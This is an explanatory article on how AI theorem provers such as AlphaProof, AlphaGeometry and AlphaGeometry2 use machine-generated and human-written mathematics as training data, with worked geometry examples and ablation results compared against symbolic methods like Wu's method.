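# Self-generated and human-written mathematics as training data for AI theorem provers

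## What counts as self-generated mathematics, and what counts as human-written?

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that takes a mathematical statement and searches for a proof. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, at first using only hand-written rules. Most of the leading provers now contain a neural network, which has to learn from examples. Mathematicians wrote some of these examples, in textbooks, contest papers, web pages and computer-checked libraries, while machines generated others, often by the million. The source of the examples matters when asking which kind of data produces more capable provers and whether a prover that learned without human data is safer. The answers to both questions depend on what "without human data" means, and the phrase covers several different claims.

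### Proofs on paper and proofs in Lean

Mathematicians ordinarily write informal proofs, in prose and symbols, for a reader who can fill small gaps. One example is a proof of Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime. For any whole number n, let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. If p were n or less, it would divide n!, and so it would also divide 1, which no prime does. Hence p is a prime larger than n. Most readers accept this proof, although it skips some steps, such as why n! + 1 has a prime factor.

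A formal proof skips no steps, because a computer has to check it. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing such proofs. Euclid's claim in Lean is `∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`, which means that there is a prime p larger than n. To prove it, the user enters tactics, short commands that run small programs and change the list of what is known and what remains to be shown. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, gives an example from Euclid's argument, the tactic `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which introduces p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Together the tactics build a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, then checks the term.

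The check is the same whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof. It is also fast. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* compares proof-checking programs on the complete 112.1-million-line export of Lean's main library. Several checkers accept the export, and the fastest takes about a minute.

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, a talk for mathematicians, warns that people still have to review the definitions. A formal statement can differ from its informal counterpart even when both are correct. Gießing, Satpute and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations*, discuss a textbook lemma that gives an inequality and the condition under which it becomes an equality. The Lean lemma that human experts had linked to it proves only the equality.

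### How a network learns to prove

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. For example, it should learn to assign a high probability to "even" after "the sum of two even numbers is". Over billions of such predictions, it learns vocabulary, notation and common patterns of argument.

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. For a prover, this dataset might pair situations in the middle of Lean proofs with the tactics that people used there. In the example above, the situation is "find a prime larger than n" and the tactic introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1.

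Reinforcement learning (RL) needs problems and a way of judging attempts, but nobody has to write out the solutions. The network proposes tactics, Lean runs them, and training adjusts the network using a reward based on the result. A simple scheme would give one point for a finished proof and none for a failure.

### Five places where human input can enter

People can contribute to a prover at five points, and a system can depend on them at some of these but not others.

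The hardest human contributions to do without are the axioms, rules and vocabulary. People chose Lean's logical foundations and the terms a geometry program uses, such as "collinear" and "equal segments". These choices limit what the program can express and reflect much accumulated mathematical judgement about which concepts are worth naming.

A prover also needs problem statements, which can come from contest archives and textbooks, a program that assembles them at random, or another neural network. A human-written problem is informative even without its solution, because someone thought it was true, interesting and solvable.

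Most people probably mean human-written example proofs when they speak of human data. A network that trains on these proofs learns to imitate mathematicians' steps, whereas one that trains only on proofs it has found by search does not, even if every problem came from a person.

General text enters through pretraining and is easy to overlook. A developer may give a network no human-written Lean proofs but still start from a model pretrained on much of the mathematical web, including many informal proofs of the same theorems.

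People wrote Lean's kernel, which judges whether a formal proof is correct, but no person needs to read the individual proofs it checks. Informal mathematics has no equivalent. According to Hubert and colleagues, the usual substitutes are comparing a final answer with a known solution, or having a system that is not fully trustworthy compare the reasoning with a reference proof. Known solutions and reference proofs are typically human work, so human data can enter through the grading even when the training examples contain none.

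DeepMind's two best-known provers relied on human-written mathematics to different degrees. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained the language model of the geometry prover AlphaGeometry from scratch, without human problems or proofs, but humans supplied the deduction rules and the menu of geometric constructions. AlphaProof learned mainly from proofs it had found itself, but it was first pretrained on mathematical text and code and fine-tuned on human Lean proofs, and its problems were machine translations of natural-language ones. "Trained on its own proofs" is therefore a fair description of AlphaProof's main phase, but it would be false to say the system was trained without human data.

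### Engines and models

Self-generated data also comes in two kinds, which differ in how human content can enter them. Engine-generated data consists of theorems and proofs from a symbolic program that applies fixed rules and has learned nothing from human text. Any human content in it comes from the rules and vocabulary. Model-generated data consists of problems, proofs or reasoning from a neural network. If that network was pretrained on human text, its output can pass on facts, styles and mistakes from that text, even when no sentence in the new dataset has a human author, so a prover trained on that output also learns indirectly from human data.

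The definition of human-written mathematics is also blurry. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counts a library as human-written when people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. That rule is sensible for comparing libraries, but too loose for deciding whether a training set contains only human work.

Their measurements suggest that AI-generated and human-written libraries are built differently. In the four AI-generated Lean libraries they studied, the average theorem has between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims proved inside its own proof, where no other theorem can reuse them. The range for the three human-written libraries is 0.21 to 0.64. Authorship may not fully explain this difference, because a human-written archive of one-off proofs averages 0.89, which is within the AI range. But that archive resembles the other human work in its design choices,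 such as how rarely it hides a result from other files. So it seems unsafe to treat model-generated Lean as the same kind of material as human-written Lean.

### Why human proofs run short

Mathlib, a community project, is the main shared library of definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean. Rothgang counts 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept new material. Mathlib is the obvious place to look for human-written proofs that a machine can check.

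The size of the Lean library depends a little on what one counts. Gießing and colleagues found 257,563 theorems and 124,377 definitions on 9 February 2026, in about 2.18 million lines of code. By August, Rothgang gave 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, but noted that Lean had generated many of them automatically. Asher and Pellegrino count only theorems, definitions and other declarations that an author wrote, and find 254,173 of them in 2.358 million lines.

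Mathlib is enormous for a work of formal mathematics, but small as training data for a neural network. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a corpus of 133 billion tokens of mathematical web text, extracted from 229.54 million pages of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Comparing the two requires a rough conversion from lines to tokens. At 20 tokens a line, Mathlib has about 47 million tokens, and the web corpus is some 2,800 times larger. At 50 tokens a line, the web corpus would still be more than 1,000 times larger.

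Choosing a different corpus changes the ratio, but web mathematics is still far larger than Mathlib. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 371 billion tokens, including code and machine-written text as well as web pages. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, gives 14.7 billion tokens for the older web collection OpenWebMath, which is still about 300 times the size of Mathlib, assuming 20 tokens a line.

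Formal proofs are scarce because they take a lot of work to write. According to Rothgang, a recent project to formalize a generalization of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series, took 28 contributors and between 35,000 and 40,000 new lines of Lean. Hubert and colleagues report that people have formalized many orders of magnitude fewer contest problems by hand than are available in ordinary language. Formal geometry proofs are even scarcer. Trinh and colleagues found very few olympiad-style ones in general-purpose languages such as Lean, in which geometry is unusually awkward to express.

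Formal text is no longer so scarce in 2026. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib, has 6.5 million lines by Asher and Pellegrino's count, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. It has had little or no line-by-line human review, and although it eases the shortage of Lean code, human-written proofs are as scarce as before.

### The precedent from Go

One reason to generate data by machine is that human-written data is scarce. Another is the suspicion that imitating people limits how good a system can become. The best-known evidence for this comes from the board game Go.

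DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its first strong Go program, on 30 million moves from games by human experts until it could predict the human move 57% of the time, according to Google's announcement. It then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 a version now known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games; it started from completely random play and had only itself as an opponent (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). In each position, a search program looked ahead using the network's current estimates and picked a move that was usually better than the network's first choice. The network was then trained to match the search program's choices and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser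 and colleagues) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

That score overstates the benefit of training without human data, because the new program also had a better network. In a separate test with fixed training data, two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training.

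Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to imitate human experts. It was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. This experiment compares imitation alone with self-play alone, so it doesn't show whether starting from human games and then training through long self-play would have done any harm. The match against Master comes closer to testing this, and Master's start from human games gave it no visible advantage. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the same general method to chess, shogi and Go and reached superhuman strength in all three.

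Even AlphaGo Zero used some human input. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring system, a network shaped to fit the board's grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. In terms of the five places, people supplied the rules and the judge, but no games or text.

Go was unusually well suited to self-play. Its rules are fixed and completely known, so a computer can play out any line of moves without error. Every game begins from the same empty board, and from there self-play can reach all the positions that matter. The developers chose a scoring system that gives every finished game a definite winner, even if play stops before the players have settled their territory. Because the opponent is a copy of the player, it is always about the right strength.

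Lean gives mathematics fixed rules, like those of a game, and checking a completed proof in Lean is as conclusive as the result of a game. But a search that runs out of time does not show that a statement is false or even hard. The larger difference from games is that theorem proving, as Hubert and colleagues point out, has no single starting position from which self-play could reach everything else. A prover therefore needs a large and varied supply of statements to work on. AlphaProof's came from problems in ordinary language, while AlphaGeometry's came from random diagrams.

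## How does AlphaGeometry make its own theorems?

AlphaGeometry's developers needed millions of theorems with proofs, so they built a program to generate them. The program builds a random diagram, uses a fixed set of rules to derive every fact it can about the diagram, and then works out which parts of the diagram each fact depends on. Those parts become the hypotheses of a theorem, the fact becomes its conclusion, and the derivation becomes its proof. Because the program finds the proof before it states the theorem, it never tries to prove statements that are false or too hard.

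### Drawing a random diagram

Trinh and colleagues' program adds one object at a time from a menu of constructions, and the resulting list of constructions is the set of premises. This avoids the contradictions that random conditions on a set of points would often produce, such as a triangle with two right angles. The menu includes simple steps, such as placing a point on the line through two existing points, and composite ones, such as taking a triangle's centroid or the centre of the circle that touches its three sides. Some constructions take a number, such as "construct X so that angle ABX equals α". The program chooses uniformly at random among the eligible constructions and never starts from a contest or textbook problem.

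Suppose that the random choices happen to produce the following diagram, which Trinh and colleagues use as their illustration:

1. Take a triangle ABC.
2. Let H be the point where the line through B perpendicular to AC meets the line through C perpendicular to AB.
3. Let D be the point where BH meets AC.
4. Let E be the point where CH meets AB.

H is the triangle's orthocentre, and D and E are the feet of the altitudes BD and CE.

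### Deriving every fact within reach

The symbolic engine derives new facts from these premises until it can find no more. The complete set of facts is called the deduction closure. The engine combines a deductive database (DD), which applies geometric rules, with an algebraic reasoner (AR), which does calculations.

Each DD rule has the form Q ← P₁, …, Pₖ, which means that the statement Q is true whenever the statements P₁ to Pₖ are all true. For example, if angles ACB and ADB are equal, then A, B, C and D lie on one circle. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the successor system, lists nine kinds of statement for the original AlphaGeometry: equal lengths, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, points on one line, points on one circle, equal angles, equal ratios, and a given value for an angle or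 for a ratio.

In the orthocentre diagram, the closure contains the fact that HA is perpendicular to BC. One way to derive it, for a triangle whose angles are all less than 90°, is this:

- Angles ADH and AEH are both right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on one circle.
- Angles BDC and BEC are both right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on another circle.
- On the first circle, angles EAH and EDH stand on the same chord EH, so they are equal.
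- On the second circle, angles EDB and ECB stand on the same chord EB, so they are equal.
- B, H and D lie on one line, so EDH and EDB are the same angle. Hence angle EAH equals angle ECB.
- Triangle BEC has a right angle at E, so angle ECB and the triangle's angle at B add up to 90°. Angle EAH and the angle at B therefore also add up to 90°, and the line AH must meet BC at a right angle.

The last two steps are angle arithmetic. Olympiad proofs contain many such steps, and a list of geometric rules covers them badly, so AR turns them into linear equations. It gives each line AB a variable s(AB), the angle between the line and the horizontal. Then "angle ABC equals angle XYZ" becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ), ignoring half turns. Logarithms make ratios linear, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

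AR then applies Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. Trinh and colleagues give an example with five quantities and three known equations:

- a − b = b − c
- d − c = a − d
- b − c = c − e

Moving everything to one side gives a row of coefficients for each equation.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
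| Equation 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Equation 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Elimination adds and subtracts multiples of the rows until a, b and c each appear in only one of them.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The rows mean that a = 1.5d − 0.5e, b = d and c = 0.5d + 0.5e. The useful result is b = d, which is not among the original equations. It holds because equation 1 puts b halfway between a and c, and equation 2 puts d there too. AR finds such facts by checking every choice of variables for three patterns: x₁ = x₂, x₁ − x₂ = x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₂ = x₃ − x₄.

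DD and AR take turns. If DD derives that AB is parallel to CD, AR gains a new row that makes the two directions equal. AR then passes any equality it finds back to DD, where it may trigger another rule. The process stops when neither can add anything, typically after a few seconds and at most a few minutes on an ordinary processor. Nothing in the engine is random or learned, so the same premises always give the same closure.

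### From a closure to a theorem

A closure is a long list of facts about one diagram, and most of the diagram is irrelevant to any given fact. The engine therefore stores each fact with the earlier facts used to derive it. Traceback follows these links backwards from a fact such as "HA is perpendicular to BC", collecting the derivation steps that led to it and the premises they started from. If the random diagram also contained a centroid and five other unrelated points, traceback would leave them out.

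A fact often has several derivations, and traceback should pick a short one. For a chain of equalities, it searches for the shortest route from one quantity to the other. The corresponding problem for points on a common line or circle is NP-hard (no fast exact method is known), so Trinh and colleagues accept an approximate answer. For algebra, they use integer programming to find the smallest combination of input equations that produces the new one. In the example above, adding equations 1 and 2 gives 2d − 2b = 0, so the proof of b = d doesn't need equation 3.

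The generator now has a correct theorem: given the triangle, its orthocentre H and the feet D and E, HA is perpendicular to BC. But the conclusion mentions only A, B, C and H, and the definition of H does not use D or E. Trinh and colleagues use the term "dependency difference" for premises that the proof needs but the statement does not. The generator moves these premises into the proof, so the new problem gives only the triangle and H, and its solution begins with "construct D and E". The result is the well-known theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point.

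D and E are now auxiliary constructions, which are the main reason for adding a neural network. The engine can derive facts only about points already in the diagram. A person solving the orthocentre problem has to think of drawing the feet, when there are infinitely many other points to choose from. The generator produces examples of this step without performing it, because the points were in the diagram from the beginning and it only had to remove them from the question.

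Traceback alone still leaves some auxiliary points that the proof doesn't need. To prune them, the generator discards each subset of the auxiliary points in turn, reruns the engine, and keeps the smallest proof that still reaches the conclusion. In the orthocentre example, pruning should be able to remove one of the two feet, because D alone is enough. Triangles DAB and DHC both have a right angle at D. Their angles at A and H are also equal, because each side of one angle is perpendicular to a side of the other. The triangles are therefore similar, so DA:DH = DB:DC. This means that triangle DBC is triangle DAH turned through 90° about D and rescaled. The turn and rescaling take line AH to line BC, so the two lines are perpendicular.

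### A hundred million theorems

Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly 1 billion sets of premises. They ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and obtained roughly 500 million proofs. Many differed only in the order in which the same theorem was written, so they rewrote each one in a standard form and removed the repeats. That left 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. Only about 9 million of the proofs contain an auxiliary construction, and the engine can find the rest on its own.

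Most of the theorems are easy. Only about 0.05% of the proofs, or some 50,000, are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the 30 problems on which its developers tested it, though the longest has 247 steps. The test problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. None of them was among the 100 million theorems, but in a collection of mostly moderate problems and well-known theorems, the developers found nearly 20 that the generator had produced. The generator seems to have covered a fair amount of ordinary geometry, while harder theorems are too numerous for random sampling to hit particular ones.

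The developers then trained a language model from scratch on this data. The model has 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny for a language model, and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. Each training example is a string containing the premises, the conclusion and the proof, in that order. They first trained it on all 100 million examples and then, for a shorter time, on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

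Pure deduction proofs are useful for training the network, even though the engine will do the deductions anyway. Whether a new point helps depends on what this particular engine can derive from it, and the proofs contain that information.

A fixed engine generates this data, and the network's own attempts at problems never become training examples. The data therefore does not improve as the network learns, unlike AlphaGo Zero's games.

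### How the model and the engine solve a problem

Given a new problem, AlphaGeometry first runs the engine. If the closure contains the desired conclusion, AlphaGeometry has solved the problem without the language model. Otherwise, the model reads the problem and proposes one new point, and the engine recomputes the closure with that point included. The two alternate until they succeed or reach a limit.

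The orthocentre problem shows why the engine can get stuck. Given only A, B, C and H, it starts with two facts, that BH is perpendicular to AC and that CH is perpendicular to AB. It can derive that the angle between BH and CH equals the angle between AC and AB, but it can't relate the direction of AH to that of BC. Once the model proposes D, the engine has the right-angled triangles it needs.

Because one proposal is rarely enough for a hard problem, AlphaGeometry uses beam search, which extends a set of partial solutions in parallel and keeps those the model scores highest. The full system kept up to 512 partial solutions and ran for up to 16 rounds. For problem 3 of the 2015 IMO, the model added three points. According to *AlphaGeometry*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, the finished solution has 109 logical steps.

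The model was trained to write whole proofs, but in this loop AlphaGeometry uses only its constructions. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't introduce an error, because the engine supplies every deduction in the final proof. AlphaGeometry then runs traceback and pruning again on that proof. On the developers' translation of IMO 2004 problem 1, this revealed an unnecessary premise. The problem places a point at the midpoint of a side, but the three points in the conclusion lie on one line even if that point is not the midpoint.

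### What AlphaGeometry2 changed

AlphaGeometry2 uses the same basic method on a larger scale. Chervonyi and colleagues rewrote the engine in C++ with a faster algorithm. On 25 IMO problems that the engine cannot solve alone, the average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds to about 3.4 seconds. The added speed helps with generating training data as well as solving problems, because the engine can process bigger diagrams and leaves time for stricter filtering.

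The new generator starts from random diagrams up to twice as large as the old one's. Its theorems have up to twice as many points and premises, and its proofs have up to ten times as many steps. The training set contains about 300 million theorems, three times as many as the old one. Chervonyi and colleagues call it an order of magnitude larger. They may be counting the total amount of text, since the proofs are longer.

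AlphaGeometry2's training data differs from the original more in balance than in size. About 9% of the original proofs had auxiliary points, compared with half of AlphaGeometry2's. If the even split holds across the whole set, the number of examples with auxiliary points rose from 9 million to about 150 million. The developers also balanced the types of conclusion, such as equal angles and points on one circle, and replaced the two stages of training with one.

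The new generator also produces locus theorems, which describe the path of a moving object, for example "when X moves along this circle, Z moves along a fixed line". The original generator could not represent movement. The new one records which points control the position of each point in a diagram. If A is the midpoint of B and C, and D is the midpoint of A and C, B and C control D. If A is instead any point on line BC, it can also slide along the line, so it counts as one of its own controlling points.

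With this information, the generator can turn an ordinary fact into a locus theorem. Suppose the engine has derived AB = AC, and some point X controls A but neither B nor C. When X moves, B and C stay fixed, and A must remain equally distant from both. The generator can then state a new theorem, that A moves along a fixed line (the perpendicular bisector of BC) as X moves. Chervonyi and colleagues list 17 patterns of this kind, which produce 11 types of locus statement.

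The old pruning method tested every subset of points, which became impractical for larger diagrams because 20 points would require about a million engine runs. AlphaGeometry2 uses a greedy method that goes through the points once, starting with those added last, and drops a point if the engine can still prove the conclusion without it. For 20 points, that takes 20 runs. Removing any one of the remaining points would leave the engine unable to prove the conclusion, although a different, smaller set might also have worked.

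The way the model and the engine split the work of solving a problem changed less. Along with the problem, the model now receives the facts that the engine has already derived, the further facts that would follow if the conclusion were true, and the facts that hold numerically in the diagram. Several searches run in parallel and share what they prove.

### Where people came in

People wrote every rule that the engine applies. Most of DD's rules come from a list that Shang-Ching Chou and two colleagues published in 2000. AlphaGeometry keeps its rules and definitions in two text files, but *Newclid* (2024), a paper on a replacement for AlphaGeometry's software, reports that the program also contains rules that are in neither file. People therefore contributed somewhat more than the files show.

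The menu of constructions is a subtler form of human input, because it affects which theorems the generator is likely to find. Trinh and colleagues attribute the rediscovery of known theorems to composite constructions such as the centroid, which by chance reproduce the premises of those theorems. With only points, lines and circles, the generator would presumably have found them much less often. Mathematicians named the centroid because it kept turning up in interesting results, so the generator benefits from their experience without being given those results. Still, most of its theorems lack the symmetry that people tend to like.

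The vocabulary also limits which problems the systems can work on. The original language covers 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the extended one covers 88%. Neither can express inequalities or problems with an arbitrary number of points. AlphaGeometry2's engine also has no rules for inversion or projective geometry, two techniques that strong contestants use.

Neither system's generator took human problems or proofs as input. Chervonyi and colleagues say they avoided human problems even as starting diagrams, partly to rule out any overlap with the test problems. During training, they used IMO problems that AlphaGeometry had already solved, but only to measure the network's errors.

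By contrast, humans wrote all the test problems and, at first, translated them into the geometry language. For AlphaGeometry2, the developers translated several dozen problems by hand and gave them as examples to Gemini, Google's general language model, which then translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the geometry language can express. Translation can change a problem. The original IMO 2004 problem 1 requires one point to lie between two others, but the generalized theorem that AlphaGeometry found does not guarantee this.

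The engine checks the generated proofs as it derives them, so no person has to. This is weaker than checking in Lean, where a small kernel verifies proofs from any source. AlphaGeometry's engine both generates the training proofs and certifies the final solutions, so a faulty rule could affect both. Checking each step numerically against the diagram gives some protection.

The two systems differ most in their exposure to general text. The original AlphaGeometry's network was trained only on the engine's output. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of AlphaGeometry2's networks the same way, but made others by fine-tuning Gemini models already pretrained on mathematical datasets. AlphaGeometry2 runs several networks together, so the system as a whole drew on human-written mathematics, even though all of its geometry theorems came from random diagrams.

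## How much of the success in geometry is due to the synthetic theorems?

AlphaGeometry's rules already imply all 100 million of its theorems, and its engine could derive any of them again given enough time. A network can still learn something useful from them because working forwards from a diagram takes far less computation than working backwards from a goal. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large primes instantly but may need years to recover them from the product. Someone who multiplied millions of pairs and wrote down the results could then factor some numbers by looking them up.

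Solving a geometry problem can require a long search for extra points to add to the diagram. Suppose a proof needs three such points and there are 1,000 plausible choices for each. At two seconds per engine run, a single processor would need about 63 years to try all billion combinations. The generator avoids this search because its diagrams contain the points from the start. Trinh and colleagues used 7.2 million processor-hours to generate theorems this way, and training compressed the results into a fairly small network. In this sense, the training data stores results that a solver would otherwise have to search for. Unlike a lookup table, the network can also generalize. If the foot of a perpendicular helped in many training diagrams with right angles, the network can propose one in a diagram that was not in the training data.

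AlphaGeometry2's models narrow the search for a proof, but their suggestions still need a lot of checking. The system solves 26 test problems with the help of auxiliary constructions. It solved only 2 of these when Chervonyi and colleagues switched off the tree search and took the models' most likely suggestion, and 9 when they took 32 varied suggestions. The other 17 needed a search through combinations of suggestions.

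### Taking AlphaGeometry apart

Trinh and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaGeometry contributed on their 30 IMO problems. On their scale, an average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of them.

| Configuration | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only (DD) | 7 |
| Full engine (DD and AR) | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed heuristics | 18 |
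| AlphaGeometry, 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, no pretraining on pure deduction proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, beam of 8 partial solutions, not 512 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, no fine-tuning on auxiliary constructions | 23 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The algebraic reasoner doubled the score from 7 to 14 without any learning, and the network added 11 more. Human-designed heuristics used in place of the network added only 4, although Trinh and colleagues ran them on 250 processors for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. These heuristics are templates such as "if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend AO beyond O by its own length".

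GPT-4, a general language model, added one solved problem, even though it had trained on a great deal of human-written mathematics. This is weak evidence against human text as training data, because GPT-4 had no training in the construction language and had to learn it from instructions and a few examples in its prompt.

Training on the first 20 million theorems accounted for 7 of the 11 additional problems solved with the network, and the other 80 million accounted for 4. That is about one problem per 3 million theorems, then one per 20 million. Returns diminish partly because the remaining problems are harder. Cutting the beam to a sixty-fourth of its size reduced the number of problems solved by 4, the same loss as from leaving out the last 80 million theorems, and so did cutting the search depth from 16 rounds to 2. More training data and more search at test time may therefore have similar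 effects, as we would expect from the idea of stored search, though Trinh and colleagues varied only one of them at a time.

"Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations" interprets the drop to 21 solved problems without pretraining as evidence that pure deduction proofs teach the network what the engine can do with a new point. This is plausible, but the network without pretraining also trained for only 1 million steps, compared with 11 million for the full version, and the shorter training could explain some of the drop.

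A difference of two or three problems out of 30 is weak evidence. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 solutions is wrong. The solution to problem 1 of the 2020 IMO assumes without proof that three points lie on one line. An engine that certifies its own solutions can miss such errors. Excluding this solution reduces AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

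The network matters less on easier problems. On 231 textbook exercises, regional contest problems and famous theorems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with human-designed heuristics solved 92.2%, a difference of about 15 problems.

### What more data did for AlphaGeometry2

Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry2 on all 45 geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 IMOs, splitting some into parts for a total of 50. AlphaGeometry2's new engine alone solved 16, the original AlphaGeometry solved 27, and the full AlphaGeometry2 solved 42. An average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

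At least 9 of the 15 additional problems depended on the extended geometry language. The old language could express only 33 of the 50 problems, so a larger training set alone could not have raised AlphaGeometry's score above 33. On the 30 problems that both systems can express, the score rose from 25 to 30, but a faster engine and a better search contributed to that gain as well as the larger training set.

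The returns to training diminish even faster here. A single AlphaGeometry2 network, combined with the engine and an ordinary tree search, solved 27 of the 50 problems after 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens. That matched the original system's score with about 0.02% of the trillion or so tokens used in the longest training runs. Everything after that, including using several networks together, added 15 problems. A network with so little training has probably learned the grammar of constructions and a few common choices of point, and a fast engine can solve many problems with those.

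### Does it help to have read human mathematics first?

AlphaGeometry2 also provides the most direct comparison of the two sources of data, because some of its networks were trained from scratch and others started from pretrained Gemini models. Before comparing them, Chervonyi and colleagues checked two other differences that could have affected the results. First, Gemini splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 300,000, whereas the geometry networks used a few thousand tokens designed for geometry. Networks of the same architecture scored the same on the IMO problems with either vocabulary. Second, Gemini had learned from ordinary language, not from AlphaGeometry's code. The researchers therefore translated all the synthetic theorems into simple English, writing for example "a d g are collinear" for `coll a d g`, and trained a new network on the translation. It scored the same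 as a network of equal size trained on the code.

They then took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, pretrained on public mathematical datasets, and fine-tuned it on the synthetic theorems. At first it predicted the proofs better than a network of about the same size trained from scratch. The difference shrank with further training and had disappeared after 200 billion tokens of geometry. On the 50 IMO problems, the pretrained model did about as well as the network trained from scratch and smaller networks.

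Human mathematics therefore gave the model a head start, but that advantage disappeared once the model had trained on enough synthetic theorems. This doesn't show that general mathematical knowledge is useless for geometry. AlphaGeometry2's networks only suggest points, which leaves little use for such knowledge. The geometry language can also express only 44 of the 50 test problems, so models that differ in ability could get similar scores near that limit.

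The pretrained model contributed something to the full system. It proposed slightly different points from the networks trained from scratch, and the full system solved more problems than any of its models did alone. Chervonyi and colleagues do not report how many of the 42 depended on the pretrained model. A version they describe as using AlphaGeometry's setup solved 38. They use that label elsewhere to mean training from scratch, so 38 is probably the score without human text, although the label might refer to the older search.

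The benefit may also come more from variety than from human mathematics. The developers trained another network from scratch with a picture of each diagram as additional input. It was no better than the others alone, but it too improved the combined system by proposing different points.

### Solving the problems without learning

If training on synthetic theorems explains the success in geometry, methods without any training should do much worse. Two of them do surprisingly well.

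Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, replaces geometry with algebra. The orthocentre theorem from the previous section shows the idea. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0), A at (a, b) and H at (x, y). The two hypotheses then become equations:

- BH is perpendicular to AC, so x(c − a) − yb = 0.
- CH is perpendicular to AB, so (x − c)a + yb = 0.

Adding them gives c(x − a) = 0. B and C are different points, so c is not zero and x must equal a. H is therefore directly above or below A, and AH is perpendicular to BC. This proof needs no auxiliary point, so a network has nothing to guess. Wu's method does the same kind of elimination systematically for much larger systems of polynomial equations and also produces the conditions, such as c ≠ 0, under which the theorem holds. However, the polynomials can outgrow a computer's memory, and the proofs are unreadable.

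Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) translated the problems by hand for an existing program and solved 15 of them with Wu's method, even though the program could not express 4 of the 30. They used a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 14 of the solutions took less than five seconds each.

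AlphaGeometry's engine solves 14 problems alone and 21 when run alongside Wu's method, as many as AlphaGeometry solves when trained on a fifth of its data. The full AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solve 27, because Wu's method solves two problems that AlphaGeometry cannot. Wu's method therefore solves 5 of the 11 problems for which AlphaGeometry needed its network, so the engine's score alone is too low a baseline for what is possible without learning.

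Duan and colleagues test the explanation more stringently with HAGeo, a system that also separates the engine from the source of new points but has no neural network. Its engine takes 1.75 seconds on average for the 30 problems, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine, and solves 15 by itself. When they added auxiliary points at random and reran the engine, up to 4,096 times per problem, the system solved 25.

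They then replaced most of the random choices with ones based on the principle that a useful point tends to lie on more lines or circles than its definition requires. HAGeo calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for such points. For example, if the midpoint of two existing points lies on an existing circle, it becomes a candidate. Each attempt adds points in up to six rounds. With these heuristics, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems on a machine with 64 processor cores.

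Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics platform. With roughly equal numbers of engine runs, AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, adding random points solved 204, and HAGeo's heuristics solved 263. With 8,192 attempts per problem, adding random points solved 218 and the heuristics solved 287.

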